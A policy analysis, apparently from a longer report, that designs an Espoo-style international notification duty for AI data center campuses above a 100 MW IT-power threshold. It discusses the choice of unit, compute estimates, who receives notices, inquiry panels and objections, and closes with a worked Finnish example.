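Suppose Finland approves the one-gigawatt campus on the Torne in June 2027, the first chips arrive on 1 November 2029, and the campus opens on 1 January 2030. Under the EU's reporting rules, the operator's first report is due on 15 May 2031, and Sweden cannot read it. Under Article V of the draft agreement, the coalition must hear about the chips by 18 October 2029. An Espoo-type duty based on size would require Finland to notify Sweden before June 2027, more than two years before the chips arrived and while Finland could still change the conditions of its approval.

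The gap is narrower in Finland than in many other places, because Swedish officials can read Finnish planning files. But someone in Sweden has to know a file exists and find time to look at it. If a country keeps its planning files closed, other governments would have to rely on satellite images, intelligence or the press, and might not notice a campus until its buildings were up.

Nuclear inspections, on which all three proposals draw, once had a similar gap. Under the IAEA's older rule, a state could withhold a new facility's design information until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Construction could be well advanced by then. Like Article V's notice of chip transfers, the deadline depended on when the sensitive material would arrive. In 1992 the IAEA began asking states to provide the information as soon as they decided to build.

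The earlier deadline has not always worked. Iran accepted it in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the later one. The IAEA maintained that Iran could not make this change on its own. In September 2009, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant it was already building near Qom.

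## Writing a size threshold for AI campuses

The shortest useful entry in the style of Appendix I would read "Data centers with an IT power of 100 megawatts or more". It would belong in a separate agreement on AI campuses that requires notice whenever a campus reaches the threshold. Adding it to Espoo's own list would achieve much less, because the test of cross-border harm would still exclude the campus in Kansas.

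### Choosing a unit

The threshold should be based on a figure that the developer knows before the authorities approve the campus, that other states can roughly check from outside, and that doesn't change every time the operator buys new chips.

| Unit | Known before approval? | Visible from outside? | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Usually, as a design maximum | Roughly, from cooling equipment and permits | Fairly, until the operator adds halls or cooling |
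| Grid connection | Yes, if the developer has an agreement with the grid operator | The substation is, but not always its agreed capacity | Yes, but it omits power generated on site |
| Number of chips | Rarely | No | No |
| Computing capacity | No | Only by guessing the chip type | No |

IT power is the best measure overall. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centers, estimates it by identifying cooling units in satellite images and calculating how much heat they can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers. Their calculated cooling capacity was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

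The same method first gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to spot a 300 MW campus that a government has failed to announce, but not to settle a dispute about a 95 MW campus.

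A grid connection is easier to audit because the figure is in a contract. But a campus with its own gas-fired power station may need only a small connection, or none when it opens. The connection also has to power the cooling. Epoch AI assumes by default that a site's total power capacity is 1.2 times its IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others, so a 120 MW connection could support 100 MW of computing equipment for one of the biggest cloud companies but 86 MW for another company.

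Counting chips is worse, because chips differ widely in computing power. According to a September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia (2026), Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei in northern China has about 213,000 Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Together they provide about 32,000 H100-equivalents. A data center in Norway used by the cloud company CoreWeave has about 20,000 chips, but they are Nvidia B200s and provide about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

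That comparison is also a reason not to base the threshold on IT power. Zhangbei uses 169 MW and the Norwegian site 42 MW, so a 100 MW threshold would cover Zhangbei but miss the Norwegian site, which has more computing capacity. If the purpose is to warn of strategic capacity, computing capacity is the natural thing to measure.

Nobody can measure a campus's computing capacity early, and outsiders struggle to measure it even later. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips Huawei's data center at Wuhu contains. Its *AI data centers updates* (2026) records that the estimate of the site's capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the estimate of its IT power moved only from 199 to 197 MW. Under a threshold of 75,000 H100-equivalents, the site would have dropped off the list even though nothing there had changed. IT power is therefore the better trigger,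 although it is only a proxy for what most governments would want to know.

### From megawatts to training runs

Two formulas connect IT power to the amount of training that a campus could do:

N = P ÷ p

C = N × R × u × T

- **P** is the campus's IT power, in kilowatts.
- **p** is the IT power needed for each chip, including its share of the servers and network, in kilowatts.
- **N** is the number of chips.
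- **R** is the number of operations per second that each chip can perform at its peak.
- **u** is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves on average.
- **T** is the length of the run, in seconds.
- **C** is the total number of operations in the run.

A 100 MW campus could power about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each (100,000 ÷ 1.4). The 1.4 kW figure is close to the 1.47 kW implied by data Globaia republished for the H100s at a Microsoft site in San Antonio. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that, 90 days (7.776 million seconds) yield about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

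The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This campus would pass that threshold in about four days. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, in less than two days, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate that the training used 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Newer chips shorten these times considerably. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its Rubin chips for a 100 MW "AI factory", or 2.5 kW per chip if all 100 MW is IT power. The times also depend heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Chips can perform more operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise than 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

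| Chip and arithmetic | Chips in 100 MW | Operations per second, per chip | Operations in 90 days at 40% | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 71,000 | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 40,000 | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 43 hours |
| H100, 8-bit | 71,000 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 days |
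| Rubin, 8-bit | 40,000 | 17.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 10 hours |

A Rubin chip equals four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly nine in 8-bit. Any agreement that used H100-equivalents would have to specify 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, or two governments could measure the same building and get answers that differ by a factor of two.

These totals assume that one run uses the whole campus for three months. Operators often divide a site among several customers or tasks, so the totals are closer to upper limits than forecasts. Utilisation matters less; at 30% instead of 40%, the 16-bit total for H100s would fall to 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

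Drafters should not derive a campus threshold from the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By the same formulas, a data center of only 4.5 MW using H100s and 16-bit arithmetic could reach that total in 90 days. Governments would then have to exchange notices about ordinary data centers.

### How many sites each threshold would cover

Epoch AI's list is the best public basis for counting AI campuses by size. The page *Map & projects* reproduces a version from June 2026, in which 29 operating sites had at least 100 MW of IT power. Ten of them had more than 300 MW, and none had reached 1 GW.

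| Threshold | Sites in June 2026 | Of those, sites still above it if Epoch AI's figure is 1.4 times too high | Rough estimate for late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 29 | 25 | 35 |
| 300 MW | 10 | 6 | 10 or more |
| 1 GW | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The November estimates start from the June list and add sites that later updates put above each threshold. Five sites outside the 29 had reached 100 MW by early November, including Huawei's at Wuhu and Horinger and Meta's at Aiken and Los Lunas. At the end of the month, Epoch AI put two American sites above 1 GW: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW.

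These counts are approximate because Epoch AI often revises its entries. The June list put the QTS Richmond site at 658 MW, which should have made it the fourth largest in late November, but Epoch AI's top five, published on November 27, did not include it.

#### What the list leaves out

The larger problem is that Epoch AI's database is missing sites. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites were as large as the known ones, there would be about 75 sites above 100 MW worldwide. The true number is probably lower, because big sites are easier to find.

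Most of the known sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. Elsewhere the researchers may have only satellite images and company announcements, which reveal little about a campus before construction starts. The list also concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and includes planned sites only once construction has begun. A notice agreement would be most useful for the projects that are hardest to find through these sources.

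Growth in the list is also an unreliable measure of construction. The list grew from 75 sites on 4 August, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026), to 99 by the end of November, partly because the researchers had looked in more places.

#### Colossus 2 and the one-gigawatt threshold

In September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center on Epoch AI's list, at an estimated 946 MW. By that estimate, a 1 GW threshold would not have covered it. If the estimate was off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure could have been between about 680 and 1,320 MW, so no foreign government could have shown from public evidence that a notice was due.

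The answer would also have changed if the threshold had counted cooling and other overhead, or planned rather than present size. With overhead included at Epoch AI's default ratio, the same campus had a total capacity of about 1,320 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 MW in 2027. It also lists four other American sites that should pass 1.6 GW in 2028, the largest being Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin at 2,263 MW.

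A threshold based on operating power would have required notice of Colossus 2 around November 2026, long after its owner had chosen the site and spent most of the money. An entry meant to give early warning has to refer to planned power.

#### Why 100 MW

A 300 MW threshold would produce fewer notices and cover about ten existing sites, few enough for a small foreign ministry to follow closely. But nine sites on the June list were between 214 and 420 MW, close enough to the threshold that an error of a factor of 1.4 could put them on the wrong side of it. Fewer than nine were above 420 MW.

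A 100 MW threshold leaves fewer such cases per site covered. It also matches the smallest size that outsiders can monitor reasonably well, since Epoch AI normally tracks a site only if it will have roughly 100 MW when complete. One hundred megawatts of new chips, or forty thousand Rubins, provides about 350,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, more than the largest AI data center had in July 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

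The threshold would create more paperwork, but a few dozen existing sites and some new ones each year would be a modest load compared with the roughly 35 cases a year under the Espoo Convention and its Protocol.

### How a fixed threshold ages

As companies build, more sites will cross whatever threshold the drafters choose. From 26 October to 5 November 2026, Epoch AI recorded four sites passing 100 MW or opening above it. The combined IT power of the sites in the data Globaia republished rose from 5.3 GW in September 2025 to 13.3 GW a year later, and would reach 30.7 GW by December 2027 under Epoch AI's projections.

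Meanwhile, each site that stays below the threshold holds more computing capacity as chips improve. At the average capacity per megawatt for those same sites, a 99 MW data center had about 86,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and about 104,000 in September 2026, and would have about 162,000 by December 2027. These averages include old chips, so a new 99 MW site would have more.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip had both grown about 1.6-fold a year. Someone tracking only IT power would therefore see the added chips but miss much of the improvement in their performance.

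Better training methods add to the problem. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same amount of computing become more capable over time as algorithms and data improve. A campus that is harmless today may therefore not be harmless in a few years, even with the same chips.

#### A threshold in operations ages too

A threshold written as computing capacity would still become outdated, because smaller and smaller sites would reach it. The revoked American reporting order applied to clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster of H100 chips needed 140 MW to reach that speed, while a cluster of Rubins needs about 63 MW.

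American export controls on fast computers used speed thresholds that kept going out of date in the 1990s. From 1998, sellers had to notify the government before exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary business machines soon became that fast, and by early 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. It could do so fairly quickly because it was changing its own rules, not a treaty.

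#### The pace of growth and the pace of amendment

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in the three years that usually separate meetings of the Espoo Parties. Growth shows some sign of slowing, but Epoch AI does not consider the slowdown statistically significant and suggests it may reflect a lull between chip generations.

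The 2004 amendment to Espoo's list took more than thirteen years to enter into force. Projecting today's growth in quarterly sales over that period is unrealistic, since it would imply an increase of more than 100,000-fold. But even if the doubling time immediately lengthened to three years, sales would still grow about 20-fold. A threshold that governments can change only through Espoo's procedure would probably be out of date before the first change took effect.

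### Keeping the figure current

The drafters could put the size threshold in a technical annex and let the parties change it by vote, without a new round of ratification. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has worked this way since it began. Its parties can tighten the limits on a substance the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change normally binds every party six months after the depositary circulates it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to its lists, and the change took effect the following June.

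Some governments will dislike this, because their parliaments would be approving a duty that other countries could later extend. Fixing a range in the treaty could reassure them. If the parties could move the threshold only between 50 and 300 MW, each parliament would know how far the duty could extend. Moving the threshold outside that range, or changing its unit, would need a full amendment.

The superintelligence draft by Scher and colleagues also allows changes to its limits on training after it takes effect. They want as few states as possible involved in each change, so that the coalition can react quickly. That suits an agreement run by the United States and China, but smaller countries might not join a notice treaty that gave them no vote on what it covered.

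#### Automatic indexing

Indexing the threshold would avoid votes. Each year, a formula could divide the threshold by the improvement in computing capacity per megawatt, so that the smallest campus covered always had about the same computing capacity. If capacity per megawatt grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, roughly what Epoch AI's projections to the end of 2027 imply, the threshold would fall from 100 MW to 36 MW after three years. Outsiders find sites of that size hard to detect, and the number of notices could grow very quickly.

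Governments more worried about the number of notices would want an index that raised the threshold as companies built more large sites. Reasonable drafters could favour either direction, but to write a formula they would have to choose one in advance.

They would also have to agree on which data to use. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li of Epoch AI. An index based on agents would have cut the threshold much further than one based on computing capacity. It would be odd for a treaty obligation to change because a private research group had corrected its estimate of a Chinese data center.

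#### A review clause

A review clause is the easiest remedy to negotiate because it commits governments only to discuss the figure, but this also makes it weak. The Espoo Parties' 2023 meeting ended a year late. If a review slipped by a year, quarterly chip sales would grow another 2.5-fold at the current rate.

A review is still useful if the parties can vote at the end of it. Two years seems a sensible interval between reviews, because some companies need about that long to build a very large campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The secretariat could publish the latest figures on computing capacity per megawatt before each review, so that governments could consult an index without being bound by it.

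### Campuses built in phases

Large campuses open a few buildings at a time. Epoch AI's figure for the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, rose from 421 to 618 and then 824 MW in October and November 2026. Part of the increase was a correction, but the campus was also still growing. If the threshold applied to each phase separately, a developer could build a very large campus in 90 MW phases and never have to give notice.

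The entry should therefore count every phase in the developer's plans. A first notice for Abilene would then have covered the full 824 MW, so the later buildings would have needed no further notice. If the developer had mentioned only the first 421 MW, each later addition of about 200 MW should have required a new notice.

A size threshold for AI campuses needs a definition of "major change", which Espoo lacks. A simple rule would cover any increase that first takes a site to 100 MW or more, and any later increase of at least 100 MW. Later increases must be measured from the capacity in the last notice, or an operator could add 60 MW one year and 60 MW the next without telling anyone. A percentage would work less well, because a 25% increase is only 25 MW at a 100 MW site but 500 MW at a 2 GW site, which is the size of a huge campus.

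The rule should apply whether or not a campus adds buildings. Alibaba added large numbers of chillers to existing buildings at Zhangbei. According to data republished by Globaia, the site's IT power rose from 85 MW in September 2025 to 169 MW in January 2026, so it passed 100 MW without any new halls. Some countries may not require a permit for work like this. Where no permit is needed, the duty should apply before the work starts, and the government would have to require operators to notify it.

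The rule would not require notice when an operator only replaces its chips. Swapping 71,000 H100s for 40,000 Rubins would give an operator about five times the capacity in 8-bit arithmetic from the same 100 MW. The drafters could add a separate trigger for this, but it would reveal something about chip types. It is also less necessary than it seems, because a government that already knows a campus's IT power can calculate the most the campus could do by putting the best chip on the market into the formulas.

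### A model entry

An entry based on these choices could read:

> 1. Data centers with a planned IT power of 100 megawatts or more, counting all phases and all buildings less than 10 kilometres apart with the same owner or operator.
>
> 2. Any change to a data center, with or without new buildings, that brings its IT power to 100 megawatts, or that adds 100 megawatts or more to the figure in the last notice.
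>
> 3. "IT power" means the most electrical power that the servers, storage and network equipment can draw at one time, excluding cooling and other overhead.
>
> 4. The Meeting of the Parties shall review the 100-megawatt figure in paragraphs 1 and 2 every two years. It may change the figure, within the range of 50 to 300 megawatts, by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The change takes effect for all Parties after six months.

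The entry covers all large data centers, although the agreement would be about AI, because a developer can describe a campus as a cloud facility when it applies for a permit and fill it with AI chips two years later. Nobody could prove that the description was false at the time. The disadvantage is that states would receive some notices about sites that have little to do with AI. Counts based on Epoch AI's list, which includes only sites with specialised AI hardware, would understate the number of notices.

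The 10-kilometre distance comes from Epoch AI's rule of thumb for deciding whether buildings belong to one data center. It prevents a company from dividing a 400 MW campus into five neighbouring 80 MW projects. A company could still put them 11 kilometres apart and connect them with fast cables, and it could also use different owners and operators on paper.

A company's incentive to split a campus to stay below the threshold depends on what a notice leads to. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centers unless an agreement prohibits them, in which case they expect states to spread the runs out in secret. Few companies would accept the extra cost of separate sites just to keep their government from sending a short letter. If governments later used the notices to decide which campuses to restrict, the incentive would be much stronger, and a threshold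 for each site would no longer be enough.

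## Choosing who receives the notice and what they may do with it

Notices under the Espoo Convention usually go to neighbouring states, but the state most worried about a large AI campus may be a rival on another continent. An agreement on AI campuses therefore has to specify who receives notices and what they may do with the information.

Distant states have some legal basis for wanting notice. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's duty to protect life covers threats from AI development on its territory, even when the people at risk live elsewhere. It cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which observed that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad. The court was writing about environmental damage, and a duty to control a threat does not include a duty to give notice of a new campus. But other governments can hardly judge whether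 a state is controlling the threat from a campus they do not know exists.

### Three possible recipients

#### Neighbours only

Each government could tell the states on its borders about every campus above the threshold. Officials already know whom to write to, and the neighbours would get early warning of new gas turbines and of demands on shared rivers. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* estimates the cross-border environmental effects of 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025.

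A host would probably accept this arrangement, because it deals with its neighbours constantly and they would learn little from the notice that they couldn't find out anyway.

For strategic warning, though, who receives notice would depend on accidents of geography. The United States would notify two countries and China fourteen, while Australia, which has no land border, would notify none. China would have to tell Mongolia about a data center like Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, but would not have to tell the United States or Japan. Finland would have to notify Russia, which may be the government it would least want to inform.

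#### All parties, through a secretariat

Under the 1975 Final Act, a state announced a large military manoeuvre to all the other participating states, near or far. Under an AI agreement, a secretariat could give each campus a permanent number and circulate the notice to all member states within, say, five days. The Espoo secretariat already does similar work under UNECE's text of the Convention, forwarding reports to the Parties and informing all of them when a state requests an inquiry.

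Small countries without their own satellites would gain the most from receiving the notice. But a government should assume that anything it sends to fifty others will become public, so the notice should contain only facts that are safe to publish, such as the location and approximate power.

A host's main reason to accept is that it would receive notices in return, but the exchange would be uneven. The United States would send the most notices, but they would reveal little beyond what its local permits already show, and it would learn about sites in countries that publish less. China would give up more secrecy and gain less, since its officials can already read American permits. It might still value hearing about American campuses on a fixed schedule, or it might want something unrelated in return.

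#### A confidential technical body

A host could instead send a fuller file, including chip types and network design, to a small body of engineers. They would check it and tell other governments only that the host had declared the site and that the file was consistent with the evidence. This would let other governments know the file had been checked without revealing the host's commercial secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency handles sensitive files on nuclear sites in a similar way, and Scher and colleagues note that its staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

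The weakness is that one office would hold everything. Its engineers would come from the member states, and every large intelligence service would try to recruit one of them or break into the office's computers. In the draft agreement on superintelligence, the technical body must also pass all its information unfiltered to the United States and China, so confidentiality protects a host only from smaller countries. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification without restraint can concentrate information and power.

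A short notice is better sent to all parties than to a technical body. Anyone can find the facts it contains in a planning file, so there is little point in keeping them secret, and a technical body would need a budget, staff and a reputation before the first notice arrived. The parties could create one later if they wanted to exchange chip types. Neighbours should also keep their rights under Espoo, because they would breathe the campus's exhaust.

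### What the recipient may do

| Entitlement | What the recipient may do | Burden on the host | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Read the notice | One short letter | The 1975 Final Act |
| Comment and consultation | Object, suggest changes, ask for a meeting | Months of letters and translation | Espoo, Articles 3 to 6 |
| Factual inquiry | Ask experts to settle a disputed fact | Handing over documents | Espoo, Appendix IV |
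| Inspection | Send people to the site | Foreign inspectors among valuable equipment | Arms control treaties |

A right to inspect adds almost nothing to early notice, because inspectors who visit a planned campus will find an empty site. Inspection becomes valuable once the chips are in place. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, without waiting for new technology, if the host let them in. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. Those terms may suit an agreement that forbids large training runs, but they are far too demanding for one that only asks governments to announce new buildings.

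Consultation suits neighbours, who can propose a taller chimney or a different source of cooling water. A distant rival has no comparable request to make. It could ask for a smaller campus, but the host would refuse. Espoo's right of public comment would also mean little, because it belongs to people in the areas likely to be affected, and a campus in Kansas affects no particular area of China.

A right to ask written questions would be more useful to distant states. The superintelligence draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. Questions are less urgent before construction, so 30 days would be enough. A recipient could ask, for example, whether the stated power includes later phases or who the operator's parent company is.

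The agreement could also restrict what recipients do with a notice, for instance by forbidding them to pass unpublished details to their own companies. Nobody could reliably verify compliance, which is another reason to keep the notice short.

Espoo's withdrawal rule is worth copying whatever recipients are allowed to do with the notice. A state can leave the Convention, but the procedure still applies to any project it has already notified. Without such a rule, a host state could announce a campus and then withdraw from the agreement when asked a difficult question.

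#### Whether a weak entitlement makes early notice easier

Espoo gives an affected state no veto, which probably helps explain why 45 Parties accept a duty to notify. If an affected state could block a project, the host would announce it as late as possible or redesign it to avoid the duty. Poland's precautionary letters about Baltica-1 fit this argument. Giving Finland full rights on request carried little risk for Poland because Finland could do no more than send comments.

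Britain did not notify other states about Hinkley Point C, and France did not notify Italy about Tricastin-1, although nobody could have vetoed either project. Notice can be a burden even without a veto, because the consultation that follows takes months and gives opponents at home documents to quote and procedures to challenge. The lack of a veto makes notice easier to accept, but states are most likely to give it early if very little has to follow.

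European rules on giving notice of military exercises started weak and became stronger. The 1975 Final Act let the host decide whether to invite observers. At Stockholm in 1986, the participating states lowered the threshold for notice from 25,000 to 13,000 troops, doubled the warning from 21 to 42 days, and accepted inspections that a host could not refuse. The negotiators could draw on eleven years of practice, but the change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered more.

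A weak entitlement might speed up a race, because a rival that receives early notice of a campus but cannot influence it can still respond by ordering a larger one. Finding the same campus by satellite a year later could provoke the same response, with more suspicion and less time to talk. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger, and this may differ between friendly and hostile states.

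### An inquiry panel for AI campuses

Espoo's inquiry commission has to predict environmental harm, as it did for the Bystroe Canal. A panel on AI campuses could have the much easier task of determining whether a site's planned IT power, counting every phase, is at least 100 MW. The experts would not have to decide what "significant" means or forecast the effects of a model that nobody has designed.

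*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evidence that a state can gather alone from evidence that requires the other state's consent. A panel could use both kinds. The state that doubts a site's size would submit satellite images and any customs or financial records of equipment purchases. The host would submit permits, power contracts and building plans.

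Each type of evidence can mislead. Air-quality permits list the backup generators, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than peak load. A power contract includes cooling and other overhead, so the panel would have to divide the figure by perhaps 1.2 to 1.4, then add the share of any on-site power station. Satellite images show cooling units, generators and substations, but only after installation.

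Combining sources helps. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. That spread would matter in a dispute about one building, but two such buildings would have about 199 MW of IT power even with the lowest estimate and the highest overhead ratio, nearly twice the threshold.

Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a site exceeds 100 MW without the host's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Chinese site's IT power at 170 MW, partly from satellite images and company statements. Even if that estimate were 1.4 times too high, the site would have 121 MW, which is still above the threshold. With the same margin of error, images alone would leave doubt about sites estimated at between about 71 and 140 MW, so the panel would need documents for those.

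The panel would also need an agreed way to read the images, because two experts who count cooling fans differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method concentrates on calculating energy use and does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Another well-known model, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only to paying customers.

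Some questions would remain difficult, because a developer may plan later phases for which it has not applied, or put neighbouring buildings under companies that appear unrelated. Before construction begins, the host holds almost all the evidence. Espoo lets its commission finish its work when a party does not cooperate, but does not specify what the experts should conclude from missing documents. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. On that principle, if a host withheld its power contract, the panel could presume that the site was above the threshold.

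The rest of Appendix IV needs only modest changes:

- Each side would still choose one expert, but from a standing list, and the secretariat would fill any vacancy within 14 days. If several states doubted the same site, they would choose one expert together.
- The panel would have 30 days to answer, with a possible extension of 15. The longest case would take 59 days, compared with about ten months under Espoo.
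- Espoo's experts must already protect what they receive in confidence. An AI panel could go further and publish only whether the site was above or below the threshold.
- Espoo normally divides the costs equally. Here the state that turned out to be wrong could pay, which would discourage governments from requesting inquiries just to obtain a rival's documents.

The answer could also be binding. Governments insisted that it be advisory under Espoo because a finding of likely harm leads to a long assessment and consultation. A finding that a campus has 100 MW would only oblige the host to send a letter.

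### Objections to the transfer

#### The leading AI states are outside Espoo

The United States never ratified the Convention, and China is not yet eligible to join. A plan to use Espoo itself would therefore fail, but a separate agreement can have different members. Distrust does not rule out such an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site coordinates under START I.

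A group of smaller states could begin without the two leading powers. The duty would cover American companies' sites in those states, but it would miss most of the world's AI capacity and would be useful mainly for testing the procedure.

#### A state could hide a campus

Wasil and colleagues list several ways to hide a data center, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the computers inside a power station. All of these are harder for larger sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed only some smaller ones, but this was a single study of sites whose owners were not hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals its sites.

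With H100s, the upper end of that range requires a site of roughly 100 MW. With Nvidia's newer Rubin chips and 8-bit arithmetic, the same capacity needs only about 28 MW, so even an honest owner would not have to give notice. Large commercial campuses are less of a worry, because a company that wants customers, permits and a 500 MW grid connection is unlikely to be able to keep its plans secret and usually does not want to.

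No one can rule out large secret sites, either. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, around a million AI chips may have no owner who can be traced through supply records. Governments should therefore treat the notices as a list of the sites other states admit to, which may be incomplete.

#### Notice could help spies and attackers

Spies would learn little from a short notice, because Epoch AI already publishes the power and construction progress of many large sites. The fear of attack is more serious than the fear of spying. The superintelligence draft would allow states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centers involved in forbidden work, and Scher and colleagues list as an advantage of concentrating chips that they are easier to disable. Governments may therefore reasonably see any international register of campuses as a list of targets.

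India and Pakistan have dealt with the same fear for decades. Under an agreement signed in 1988, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises. The lists make the promise workable because each side knows which places it must not hit. A notice agreement for AI campuses could include a similar promise. It would not restrain terrorists, and a state in a major war might break it, but such a state would probably already know where the campuses were.

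#### Notice could delay construction

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 500 MW campus costs about $19 billion. If capital costs 8% a year, each month that the finished campus stood idle would cost about $127 million. Developers will therefore resist anything that delays a project by months.

A full Espoo procedure might delay an AI campus. The procedure for Baltica-1 took more than two years, while the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. An information notice need not cause any delay if the government sends it while the permitting authority is studying the application and no work has to stop for the replies. The delay would come from environmental consultation with neighbours, which existing law may already require of the developer.

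#### Findings come too late

Espoo's compliance findings have often come after construction, and the Parties have sometimes taken years to endorse them. An AI panel would avoid some causes of delay because it would answer a narrow question on short deadlines, without waiting for a conference. But the deadlines begin only when somebody requests a panel. If no foreign government notices a converted factory until its cooling units appear, even a 44-day inquiry could finish after the first training run has begun. The best protection against this is a national law that requires developers to declare their planned IT power in the first permit application, with a fine large enough to deter violations.

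### A 500 MW campus 40 km from a border

Suppose a developer wants to build a campus in Finland, 40 km from Sweden, in two phases of 250 MW of IT power each. With overhead, the campus will draw 625 MW, all from its own gas-fired power station. Finland and Sweden are both Parties to the Espoo Convention. Suppose they have also joined a new agreement with a 100 MW threshold and a secretariat. The day numbers are invented, except for the 36 days Sweden takes to reply to the Espoo notice, which is how long it took for Baltica-1.

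| Day | Step | Espoo or new? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer applies for its first permit and declares 500 MW of IT power across both phases | The application is ordinary national law; the declaration is new |
| 7 | An official compares 500 MW with the threshold | New |
| 12 | The official checks the power station against Appendix I and considers harm to Sweden | Espoo |
| 14 | Finland sends a short notice to the secretariat | New |
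| 14 | Finland sends Sweden an environmental notice, with a date for its reply | Espoo |
| 19 | The secretariat numbers the campus and circulates the short notice | New |
| 21 | Finland informs its own public | Espoo, as the latest time for notifying Sweden |
| 49 | The period for written questions from any party ends | New |
| 50 | Sweden replies that it will take part in the assessment | Espoo |
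| 79 | Finland answers the written questions | New |

The size check on day 7 is arithmetic. At 50% efficiency the power station burns fuel at a rate of 1,250 MW, more than four times Espoo's threshold. The environmental check on day 12 requires judgement, because whether the station's emissions of about 1,600 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year could cause significant harm 40 km away depends on the wind, the chimneys and the existing pollution. Under the Implementation Committee's cautious standard, Finland should notify Sweden unless it can exclude such harm.

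From day 50, Sweden has Espoo's full rights of comment and consultation, while a country such as Japan has only the short notice and Finland's answers. Japan can still use these to make a rough estimate of the campus's computing capacity. The campus could hold about 200,000 Rubin chips, equal to roughly 1.8 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. If the operator ran all of them at 40% of peak speed, it could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about two hours.

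The result changes if the campus buys its electricity from the grid. Its diesel generators would still be large enough for Espoo's list, at least as Finland counts them, but they would run for only a few hours a year. An official could probably rule out significant harm at 40 km, so Sweden would receive no environmental notice. It would instead get the same short notice as Japan, and could write to Finland under Article 3(7) if it disagreed about the exhaust.

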